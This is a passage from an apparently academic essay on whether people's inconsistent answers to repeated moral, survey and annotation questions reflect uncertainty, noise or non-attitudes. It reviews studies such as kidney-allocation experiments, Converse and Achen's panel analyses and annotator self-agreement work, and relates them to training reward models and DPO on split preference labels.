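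Whether people would correct their inconsistent answers depends on whether they think the same question should get the same answer. In Los Angeles, most of the students who had answered inconsistently defended doing so. In the online experiment with costly coins, 90% of participants noticed the repeated questions, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described hedging. Inconsistency was so common that many of the people who tried to be consistent must have failed, and they would presumably want to revise at least one answer.

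A researcher should therefore ask participants whether they accept the rule before showing them where they broke it. A participant who accepts it and then drops the three choices of B gives some evidence that those choices were errors. One who rejects the rule may have a reason for giving mixed answers. A third might accept the rule, see the conflict and still be unable to say which answer to give up. Forcing this participant to pick one would make the record consistent, but the AI would then learn from an answer the participant had just declined to endorse.

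## Studies that let people report doubt directly

Researchers can avoid recording answers that people don't endorse by letting them decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same fifteen questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. The first group, of 62 people, could choose a patient or flip a coin. The second group, of 60, had to choose a patient.

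| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| No coin | 751 | 149 | – |

The first group used the coin for 30% of their answers, close to the 26% who chose a coin toss in Keren and Teigen's kidney case. (Language models rarely do so, as Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

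If undecided people had no leaning, they would split evenly when they couldn't choose a coin flip. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes, but that patient got 83% in the group without the coin option. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues reject both methods at the 1% significance level. Their test treats every answer as independent, although each person gave fifteen, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1% level implies.

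The figures also give a rough estimate of which way the undecided people leaned. If everyone who picked a patient would have picked the same one without the coin option, the people who chose the coin would have had to pick the more popular patient about 71% of the time to reach 83%. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be undecided even when the patients are not equivalent. The result does rule out exact ties, but a small preference for one patient would produce a 71/29 split, so most of these decisions could still be close calls.

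Closeness is a less natural explanation for the tenth question, the only one on which most people (35 of 62) chose the coin. In the group without a coin, 54 of 60 picked the same patient. By the same calculation, about 34 of the 35 people who chose the coin would have picked that patient too. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case in which the only difference between the patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people prefer to flip a coin, but nearly all choose the lighter drinker if they have to pick. They can see which patient has the slight advantage and may think it is too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. If a researcher repeated the question without a coin, their answers would probably be very stable.

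The fourth question shows the opposite pattern. Only 9 of 62 people wanted the coin, but the other group split 42 to 18. Across all fifteen questions, the number of people who chose the coin has almost no correlation with the number who picked the less popular patient when there was no coin. (This calculation corrects the first question's coin count from 2 to 26, which the group size and the total require.)

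The 42 to 18 split may only reflect disagreement between people, but a more lopsided split is more informative. If 90% of a group's answers favor one patient, and each person answers independently with the same odds each time, answers will change between repetitions at most 18% of the time on average. That is far below the 56% who wanted the coin on the tenth question. People may therefore rarely change their answers even when many of them say they are undecided.

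### What makes people choose the coin

McElfresh and colleagues modeled three explanations of indecision mathematically. People might choose the coin because of the difference between the patients, because of how appealing both patients are, or because each patient is better in some respect. In every model, patients A and B have utilities u(A) and u(B), and each of the three responses (A, B or the coin) has a score. The probability of a response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three scores. The threshold λ controls how readily the person chooses the coin, and g is the absolute difference between the two utilities. The table leaves out B's score, which mirrors A's.

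| Model | When the person tends to choose the coin | Score for A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients seem about equally good | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Large difference | One patient seems much better | u(A) − u(B) | 2g − λ |
| Both unappealing | Neither patient seems good enough | u(A) | λ |
| Both appealing | Both patients seem very deserving | u(A) | 2 × the lower utility − λ |
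| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | A's smallest lead over B on any feature | λ |

The large-difference model seems odd, and McElfresh and colleagues included it mainly for completeness. The both-appealing model is harder to interpret than its name suggests. With the scores in the table, and ignoring noise, the model predicts a coin flip only if the lower utility minus the gap is greater than λ, so the patients must be fairly close as well as appealing. The paper's appendix uses different scores, which depend only on whether both patients are above the threshold.

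These models also describe what undecided people might do when there is no coin. Suppose our participant follows the small-difference model with a utility gap of 0.42 in A's favor and a threshold of 0.78, and so chooses A 35% of the time, B 15% and the coin 50%. Without the coin, the participant might keep reconsidering until they settle on a patient, which gives a 70/30 split. Or they might pick at random whenever they would have chosen the coin, which gives 60/40. McElfresh and colleagues allow for a mixture of the two. A developer who saw only a 60/40 split could not tell whether the participant had a weak preference or had a stronger one but picked at random when undecided.

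In Study 2, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs with the coin available, and another 132 judged the same pairs without it. The researchers excluded 26 people in the first group who never used the coin, then fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows the number of people for whom each model fitted best and the typical probability it gave to the answers in the test half.

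| Model | Best for, with coin (106 people) | Typical probability, with coin | Best for, no coin (132 people) | Typical probability, no coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
| Large difference | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Both unappealing | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Both appealing | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Conflict | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Standard logistic | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
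| Random answers | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

No single explanation fits everyone. Among people who could choose the coin, the small-difference model was the best of the five indecision models for more people than any other, which supports near-indifference as a common reason for choosing the coin. The both-appealing model came second, but it also depends partly on how close the two options are. The neural network predicted some people's choices very well but did worse than random guessing for the typical person, and it does not explain why anyone was undecided.

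The results from the group without a coin are weaker evidence about indecision. McElfresh and colleagues point out that both difference models beat the standard logistic model there. But the difference models separate the two patients' scores by twice the utility gap, which lets them describe more decisive people within the limits the researchers set on the weights for the patients' features. This alone may explain their advantage, since the two models based on appeal, which do not double the gap, did no better than the standard logistic model.

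Moral conflict may still matter despite the conflict model's poor results. Only about one random pair in eight has a patient who is better on all three features, so a rule based on dominance is too coarse to separate easy trade-offs from hard ones. A subtler model might also have been hard to estimate with twenty answers per person for fitting.

### Confidence as a predictor of reversals

McElfresh and colleagues did not ask the same person any question twice. The evidence that doubt predicts reversals comes from choices based on personal preference. In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found that people who had low confidence in a choice were more likely to change their minds when they faced it again. The effect was stronger in people whose confidence reports were more accurate. In *Considering What We Know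 and What We Don't Know*, people rated items one at a time, then chose between them in pairs. Their choices matched their earlier ratings more closely when they had been more confident in both ratings.

These results count against careless slips as the main cause of reversals, since a slip should not lower confidence. They do not distinguish doubt from noise in a close comparison, because a close comparison can also leave people unsure.

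Some reversals may also be real changes in a person's priorities. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyzes an experiment in which thirty people chose between pairs of snacks and saw each snack several times. The value they placed on the snacks changed during the session. If moral priorities change as quickly, it is a mistake to count every flip within a session as an error, as the true-and-error model does.

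In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured doubt as a percentage. Participants said how much money they would accept in place of a lottery, then reported how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber call the gap between this certainty and 100% cognitive uncertainty. In a separate task, participants estimated a probability from limited evidence and reported how certain they were that their estimate was within one percentage point of the best possible one. Each task had 500 participants, who answered some questions twice.

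People who reported more doubt gave more variable answers, but the correlation was only 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for probability estimates. The reports of doubt were more consistent, correlating at about 0.7 between the first and second time a person faced a question.

Two answers are too few to measure how variable a person is, because a highly variable person can give similar answers twice by chance. The link may therefore be weak even if people judge their own doubt well. Suppose people know exactly how variable they are, someone one standard deviation above average varies about 1.65 times as much as the median person, and each person's answers are normally distributed. The correlation between stated doubt and the difference between two answers would still be only about 0.4. Correlations of 0.27 and 0.30 look considerably stronger when compared with 0.4 than with 1.

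Enke and Graeber's measure does not show whether participants are unsure of their own taste for risk or just find the arithmetic hard. Participants reported more doubt when the researchers replaced simple percentages with formulas. In a related experiment on choices between earlier and later payments, participants who reported uncertainty were twice as likely to revise a decision to follow professional economists' advice (Enke and Graeber, 2022, *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*). Reported doubt may therefore identify answers that people are willing to reconsider, although nobody has the same authority on who should get a kidney as economists have on payments.

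### Chosen odds as a measure of confidence

Another approach is to let people set the odds themselves. In the experiments in *Measuring subjective decision confidence* (Arts, Ong and Qiu, 2023), participants compared a lottery with thirteen sure payments between 0 and 10 euros. The simple version of the lottery paid 9 euros or 1 euro with equal chances. For each comparison, participants used a slider to set their chance of getting the lottery instead of the sure payment, and the setting affected what they might earn. They separately reported their confidence in words, from "Surely" one option to "Surely" the other. In one experiment, they also gave percentages.

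The chosen odds closely followed reported confidence, with median correlations between 0.86 and 0.89. The range of payments probably explains much of this correlation. Anyone should be sure that they prefer the lottery to nothing and 10 euros to the lottery, so two measures that both reflect this will correlate strongly even if they differ for the payments in between.

The experimental changes are more convincing evidence of a link. Making the lottery more complicated lowered participants' confidence and moved their chosen odds closer to 50/50, while giving them more experience with it did the opposite. In one experiment, Arts and colleagues collected the measures in separate sessions at least a week apart, so participants could not just copy one answer into the next.

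Arts and colleagues also found that people chose an option less often when they were less confident in it. But this finding compares different people and decisions, so it does not show how often one person would change their answer to a repeated question. In the Zurich experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the odds students chose for each option usually did not match how often they had chosen it earlier. Chosen odds may therefore measure someone's confidence without predicting how often they will give each answer.

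In the kidney case, a participant who set A's chance at 70% might have a credence of 0.7 that A has the stronger claim, or might be certain that A does and want to be fair to B. The slider setting equals a participant's credence only if the participant chose to set it that way.

### Measuring moral credence

People who report doubt about a kidney choice may be unsure only about the facts. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues found that people's choices in moral dilemmas were associated with how likely they thought the outcomes were, regardless of the type of dilemma.

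Psychologists have only recently begun to study doubt about values separately from doubt about facts. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to order steak who knows that the animal had good living conditions, but isn't sure whether animals have a moral status that makes it wrong to raise them for food. More facts about the farm would not resolve this doubt. In *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?* (Theisen and Germar, 2024), the uncertainty that people without philosophical training had about moral judgments fell along two dimensions, which closely matched doubt about facts and doubt about values.

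Researchers have also asked people how probable they think moral theories are. Theisen, Germar and Funke (2021), in *Taking moral uncertainty into account*, studied the subjective probability, or credence, that people give to consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an act determine whether it is right. Their first study suggested that this credence and people's degree of moral uncertainty interact to affect how they evaluate an act, and the team designed a simpler study to check the result. In *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, the same team proposes that people multiply their credence in each moral position by the value that position gives the act. If so, credences would be hard to infer from choices when the stakes are unequal.

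It is also unclear what an ordinary person's moral credence would be about. In the survey reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019), most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Someone with this view can still be torn over who should get a kidney, but "70% sure that A should get it" cannot mean a 70% chance of matching an objective moral fact. It might be a prediction of what the person would conclude after more thought, or a measure of how strongly they feel each consideration. The interpretation matters because only the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

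### Can people report their own doubt?

People can be wrong about how sure they are. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* cites research finding that people tend to overestimate their certainty when the evidence is ambiguous, and that they can do better than chance while saying they are guessing. That research concerns judgments with correct answers. On moral questions, researchers can check confidence only against other things people say or do, such as whether they later change their answer.

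People may also have social reasons to hide moral doubt. Elsewhere in his research, Theisen found that people did not see moral ignorance as an excuse for wrongdoing. Someone who expects this reaction may prefer to sound certain about who deserves a kidney, which would make doubt look rarer than it is.

The coin can also overstate doubt. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes used it to avoid a hard decision and perhaps to avoid personal responsibility. Someone could be certain that patient A has the stronger claim and still not want to turn patient B away. Researchers could test this by adding an option to let a doctor choose. Participants who want to avoid responsibility should often switch to the doctor, while those who want to give both patients a chance should stay with the coin.

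Asking people about their past answers can also mislead researchers. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with an option they rejected and see whether the person objects. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that people who had been unsure of their choice were less likely to report the swap. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the false result, while others noticed the swap but did not mention it until later. So if a participant in a kidney study accepts an earlier choice of B when a researcher shows it to them, they may not have endorsed it before then.

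### A direct test of the credence reading

McElfresh and colleagues let people express indecision about kidney patients but did not ask the same person again. Folke and colleagues, and Enke and Graeber, measured people's confidence and had them answer repeatedly, but not on moral questions. The most direct test of whether inconsistent moral answers reflect uncertainty would be to collect both confidence and repeated answers for the same moral questions.

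In one session, participants would say how likely they think it is that A has the stronger claim and how sure they are of the facts. In later sessions, they would make the forced choice several times, with other questions in between. Keeping the measures apart would make people less likely to adjust their stated confidence to fit an answer they have just given.

The table shows the flip rates that three simple models predict for people with different credences, assuming independent answers and equal stakes.

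| Stated credence in A | One draw from credence per answer | Majority of three draws | Always backs the likelier view, except for 5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | 10% |

If flip rates fell as stated credence moved away from 0.5, this would support the credence reading over constant slips. It would not rule out near-indifference, because the patients' claims may also seem closest when people are least sure. The researchers would therefore need to compare pairs where the participant is confident that A's claim is slightly stronger with pairs where the participant thinks one patient's claim is much stronger but isn't sure which. Answers to the first kind of pair should be less stable if noise in close comparisons causes the reversals, while answers to the second kind should be less stable if moral doubt causes them.

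## Repeated answers in opinion surveys and annotation data

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why people change their answers, and their explanations also apply to the kidney case. The dispute began with Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, and about 35% switched. If they had answered by tossing a coin, 50% would have taken the same side both times. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is evidence against gradual changes of mind.

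Converse concluded that many respondents had no attitude to report. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. In the most extreme version of his model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin, so anyone whose answer changes must belong to the second group.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed the same panel and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. His model assumes that each person has a lasting attitude but reports it with a fresh error each time, so it treats a flipped answer as a response error. Answers should then correlate equally well over two years and over four, as Converse found. If the correlation is 0.4 over both intervals, for example, the model attributes the whole gap between 0.4 and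 1 to error and implies that the underlying attitudes did not change. Achen's estimates of the underlying attitudes were far more stable than the raw answers. The errors were also about as large among educated and politically interested people as among everyone else, so he blamed vague questions more than uninformed respondents.

If answers are simply for or against and don't drift over time, the share of people who change sides over three interviews can't be used to choose between these models. Three such answers either all match or contain exactly two mismatched pairs, so a flip rate of 35% between any two interviews means that 52.5% of people will change sides at least once in three, whichever model is right. A fourth interview would start to separate the models.

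| Answers over four interviews | 30% have a fixed opinion, 70% toss a coin | Everyone has an opinion and misreports it 23% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 39% | 36% |
| Three to one | 35% | 46% |
| Two to two | 26% | 18% |

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) proposed that most people hold a mixture of considerations for and against a policy, rather than either one attitude or none, and answer from whichever considerations are on their mind. In a survey that asked people what they had thought about while answering and repeated the same questions about a month later, those who had mentioned considerations on both sides were more likely to change their answer. On this view, people who change their answer are responding honestly both times but drawing on different considerations.

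On Achen's model, our participant's ranking of the patients never changed, and the three choices of B were mistakes. Zaller and Feldman would expect the participant to choose B on days when years of life came to mind first. Their account is close to the sampling hypothesis, except that the person draws reasons instead of possibilities and need not feel any doubt while answering. Converse's coin tossers are the worst fit. Someone with no view should split evenly once the experimenters have shuffled the positions of the patients, so a lasting 70/30 split requires some source of preference for A.

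### Treating every reversal as error

The older panels waited weeks or years before repeating a question, so respondents could easily have had different considerations in mind the second time. Clayton and colleagues tried to remove this possibility by repeating a question within minutes. They replicated eight published conjoint studies, in which people choose between profiles, such as those of political candidates or housing developments. Each respondent saw five pairs and then the first pair again, with left and right swapped. Depending on the study, 73 to 81% gave the same answer both times, averaging 77%. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

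The correction uses their swapping-error model, in which people sometimes report the opposite of their true preference. If τ is the probability of a swap, independent for each answer, and R is the share of repeated answers that match, then

τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

With R = 0.77, the square root is 0.735 and τ is about 0.13. If 60% of respondents picked the incumbent, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.133) / 0.735, or about 64%. The correction always moves a share away from 50%. It also enlarges every estimated effect of an attribute, here by a factor of 1.36, so a 10-point effect becomes nearly 14 points.

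Comparisons between groups can change more drastically, because some groups answer less consistently than others. In the replicated studies, the correction reversed the sign of about 5% of the differences between groups. In one study, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction they appeared less opposed. A developer who compared the moral views of two groups of annotators without repeating any questions could also get the direction of a difference wrong.

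Like the true-and-error model, this correction counts steady doubt as error. If a hundred people all had a credence of 0.7 in A and chose A with that probability each time, τ would be 0.3 and the corrected share for A would be (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 100%. If instead 70 people were firmly for A and 30 firmly for B, their repeated answers would always match and the share would stay at 70%. The correction does usefully separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers.

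Clayton and colleagues describe much of the variation in conjoint answers as "effectively random noise". Two of their results support the view that this variation arises quickly. Inattention explained little of it, and when they repeated a candidate survey after about a week, 79.5% of the conjoint answers still matched. That is no lower than the 77% they found within minutes, although the surveys covered different topics. If people's priorities had been shifting from week to week, the longer gap should have lowered the figure. Answers to three ordinary questions about party and policy in the same survey matched more often, at 87 to 97%, so people seem to waver more when they have to trade off several things at once.

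But answers that change quickly may not be errors. A person may change an answer deliberately, and someone who bases an answer on one or two considerations could think of different ones a few minutes later.

Random utility models predict more reversals on close comparisons, but Clayton and colleagues found that reliability hardly depended on how complex or how different the two profiles were. In the kidney experiments, by contrast, answers to easy pairs were almost perfectly stable. These findings may not actually conflict, because the conjoint figures average over many respondents. Two candidates who seem close to one voter can be an obvious choice for another, so the share of voters who find the choice close may be similar for every pair.

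### Agreement with oneself and with others

AI developers rarely have a second label from the same annotator for the same item. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. More than half of those were about machine translation. Reporting how well annotators agree with one another is standard practice.

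Abercrombie and colleagues propose using the two measures together to interpret disagreement.

| Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The item is straightforward and the labels are good |
| High | Low | The item is subjective, and annotators have steady but different views |
| Low | Low | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless |
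| Low | High | Systematic errors, or values that changed across the population |

They expect the last combination to be rare, and arithmetic supports this. If each annotator has fixed odds of giving each label, two annotators can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average. For the combination to occur, annotators would have to change their answers together, as might happen after a public event such as the #MeToo movement.

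Moral uncertainty has no row of its own. An item that most annotators are torn over falls into the third row, along with items that they labeled carelessly. If only a few are torn and the rest are firm, their uncertainty doesn't show up in the average.

The researchers tried out the scheme on 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people labeled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart.

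| Task | Same label by the same person | Same label by two people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The first task, which comes closest to a moral judgment, had a flip rate of about 26%. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found a nearly identical result for hate speech, with annotators agreeing with themselves 74.5% of the time. Even the most consistent person in the four-task experiment repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

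If all annotators had the same odds of giving each label, two people would disagree as often as one person disagrees with themselves. Across the four tasks, two labels by one person differed 26% of the time, and labels by two people differed 33% of the time. Individuals' inconsistency could therefore account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between people. In our kidney example, by contrast, the nearly even split came mostly from lasting differences between people. A developer who wants to represent a range of moral views needs to tell these situations apart, which requires more than one label per person.

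Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they failed to confirm the four interpretations. Two postdoctoral researchers classified each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and the final classifications had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The experiment was also small, and because Abercrombie and colleagues picked contested items, the 26% doesn't apply to annotation in general.

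The length of time between answers doesn't clearly show why they differ, either. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the interval grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. This could happen because annotators' views change, or because they remember their first label for a while and then forget it.

People also answer inconsistently when no values are involved. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022), annotators rated how likely it was that a blurry or uninformative picture came from a video of an event such as a wedding. Five of them rated 60 pictures again five months later. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.79, while different people's ratings correlated at 0.67. Moderate self-disagreement is therefore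 not by itself a sign of moral uncertainty.

### Similar prompts in human feedback data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply Converse's argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's preferences without checking whether the answers are preferences. They place answers on a scale from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, through preferences that people construct on the spot, to genuine preferences. They treat artifacts of the rating task, such as confusion about what to rate, as a separate category.

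Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the first, in which 1,500 people from many countries talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to repeat items, so the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored. They used software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points.

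By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. A robustness check on nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs gave a similar rate, about 55%.

But these rates are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves, because they count answers to similar items, not just identical ones. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same reply. In the other 70, the person had scored two different replies to the same prompt. Even someone with perfectly stable preferences should score a good reply and a bad one differently. The larger pool probably contains many more pairs of this kind, since PRISM participants often compared replies from several models to the same prompt.

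The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the pairs. In one of these pairs, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic story about the cat's injuries and decline. By the classification in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

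The other three pairs are more informative, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. Annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. Two prompts asked how to override the controls of a nuclear reactor, and one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. The first scored 15 points higher on average, so the wording affected many people in the same direction. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software produced large differences almost as often, but their average scores were nearly equal. That looks more like random variation, or wording that affected people in opposite directions. Without ratings of the identical prompt on two occasions, we can't tell how much of the differences in either pair the wording caused.

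In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, by the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and do not say how many exact repetitions received similar scores.

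The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts of the rating task and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They based these classifications largely on content. They counted a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference someone might have about it. One person scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These are sensible guesses, but someone who scored the greeting may have used the slider carelessly. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the sample provides very little evidence about moral judgments.

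Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. But they measured inconsistency by how widely an annotator's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with a random set of prompts. An annotator who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on that theme would look inconsistent, while one who rates them all as very harmful would look consistent. The result may show that strict annotators make fewer distinctions, without anyone contradicting themselves.

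### Checks for new data

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for new datasets: repeat the same item later, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare answers to different items about the same value. In the cheapest version, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 project, developers would repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between.

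Each annotator would see at least 15 to 20 repeated items. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but it gives only a rough estimate of an individual's flip rate, which is how often they change their answer when an item is repeated. With 20 repeated items and a true flip rate of 25%, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Averages over many annotators would be much more precise.

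Interpreting the results is a bigger problem. Under the proposed scheme, an annotator whose repeated choices match about half the time is probably reporting non-attitudes, and developers should exclude those answers or give them less weight. Our participant's answers to the kidney pair match 58% of the time. If all the repeated items were as hard as that one, the check would barely distinguish someone who cares deeply and is torn from someone who doesn't care. Ghafouri and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They accept that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference, provided that a preference exists and that wording or order didn't produce the variation. Repeated answers alone can't establish that a preference exists.

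For existing datasets without repeated questions, conjoint research offers a better way to use similar questions than treating them as repetitions. Clayton and colleagues plotted how often people gave matching answers to two questions against the number of attributes that differed between them, then extended the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result was close to the rate they measured by repeating a question. A developer could try the same with prompts, but differences between prompts are harder to count than differences between conjoint profiles, so the developer would need at least some true repetitions to check the method.

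### Separating the sources of variation

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework for labels that draws on the same measurement theory as Achen's work. In this framework, each annotator on a subjective task has their own intended label for an item, which may differ from other people's. The label they actually give also depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits, such as missing sarcasm, and situational noise, such as tiredness or distraction.

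Chew and colleagues tested the framework on *VARIERR NLI* (2024), a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built to distinguish errors from legitimate differences. For 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained each label. A month or more later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told who had written it. They upheld 89% of their own. Annotators often stood by labels that others disputed. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds of annotators rejecting their own labels were about a third lower.

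This is a milder test than asking the question again, because an annotator could find an old explanation reasonable and still choose a different label today. The annotators also saw one another's explanations, which may have exposed mistakes or changed their minds. But the method has an advantage over simple repetition in identifying slips, because the annotator reviews the reason along with the answer. A participant who had mixed up the two kidney patients would probably notice the mistake.

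The framework has no separate component for a person's doubt. Variation counts as a property of the item if every annotator wavers over it, and as situational noise if only our participant does. Chew and colleagues also warn that the components are hard to separate when a dataset has few annotators or few repetitions, and this dataset had four annotators.

A study of a single reader shows that changes that look like noise can have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the plot, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Shvets measured agreement between the attempts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries, but only between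 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the unstable labels.

In two of the myths, the expert tended to go through the same plot roles each time but start them one step earlier or later. A simple count of mismatched labels would greatly overstate the expert's confusion. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and the study covers one person and no moral questions, so it is only a suggestion of what to look for. In kidney choices, the equivalent would be a participant who always cites the same considerations but varies slightly in when one outweighs another.

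Instability matters most to developers on contested items, such as possibly offensive texts. In annotation studies, a person's second label for such an item differs from the first about a quarter of the time, so a single label is weak evidence of what that person would say next month. These studies can't show why the labels change, because most collected only two labels per item from each annotator and didn't record how sure the annotator was. Two labels are compatible with every explanation from Converse's to Zaller and Feldman's.

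A developer could repeat 100 items three times for the cost of repeating 300 items once. With four answers per person to each item, a group in which some people answer at random and others answer firmly begins to look different from a group in which everyone wavers a little. Persistent doubt and persistent error would still look the same without confidence ratings and reasons.

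## Training on split labels as noise or as graded targets

A reward model learns by adjusting its scores to reduce a loss, a number that is larger the worse the scores fit the labels. Let z be patient A's score minus patient B's, so that the model's predicted chance of A is σ(z). The standard pairwise loss for one label is

loss = −ln σ(z) if the person chose A, or −ln σ(−z) if the person chose B

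If a developer trains on all ten of our participant's answers, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(z) − 0.3 ln σ(−z). Its slope is σ(z) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A is exactly 0.7, at a gap of z = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A developer who reduces the ten answers to the majority answer trains on −ln σ(z) alone. That loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops, and labels on similar pairs also limit the gap because the same network scores them all.

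A soft label is a training target that is a probability. A single soft label of 0.7 for A gives the same average loss as the ten separate answers, seven of them for A, so training on either leads to the same gap between the model's scores for A and B. That gap fits someone who slightly favors A and sometimes errs, or someone who has a credence of 0.7 in A and chooses it with that probability. The developer favors one explanation only by deciding that some of the answers don't express the person's preference and need correcting.

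Much of the research on this decision uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss is the same, but an output's score is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

### One split, several fitted preferences

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label starts out as the true preference and then flips with a known probability ε, below one half. This is the swapping error of Clayton and colleagues, now built into training. The resulting bias-corrected loss for a label of A is

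[−(1 − ε) ln σ(z) + ε ln σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

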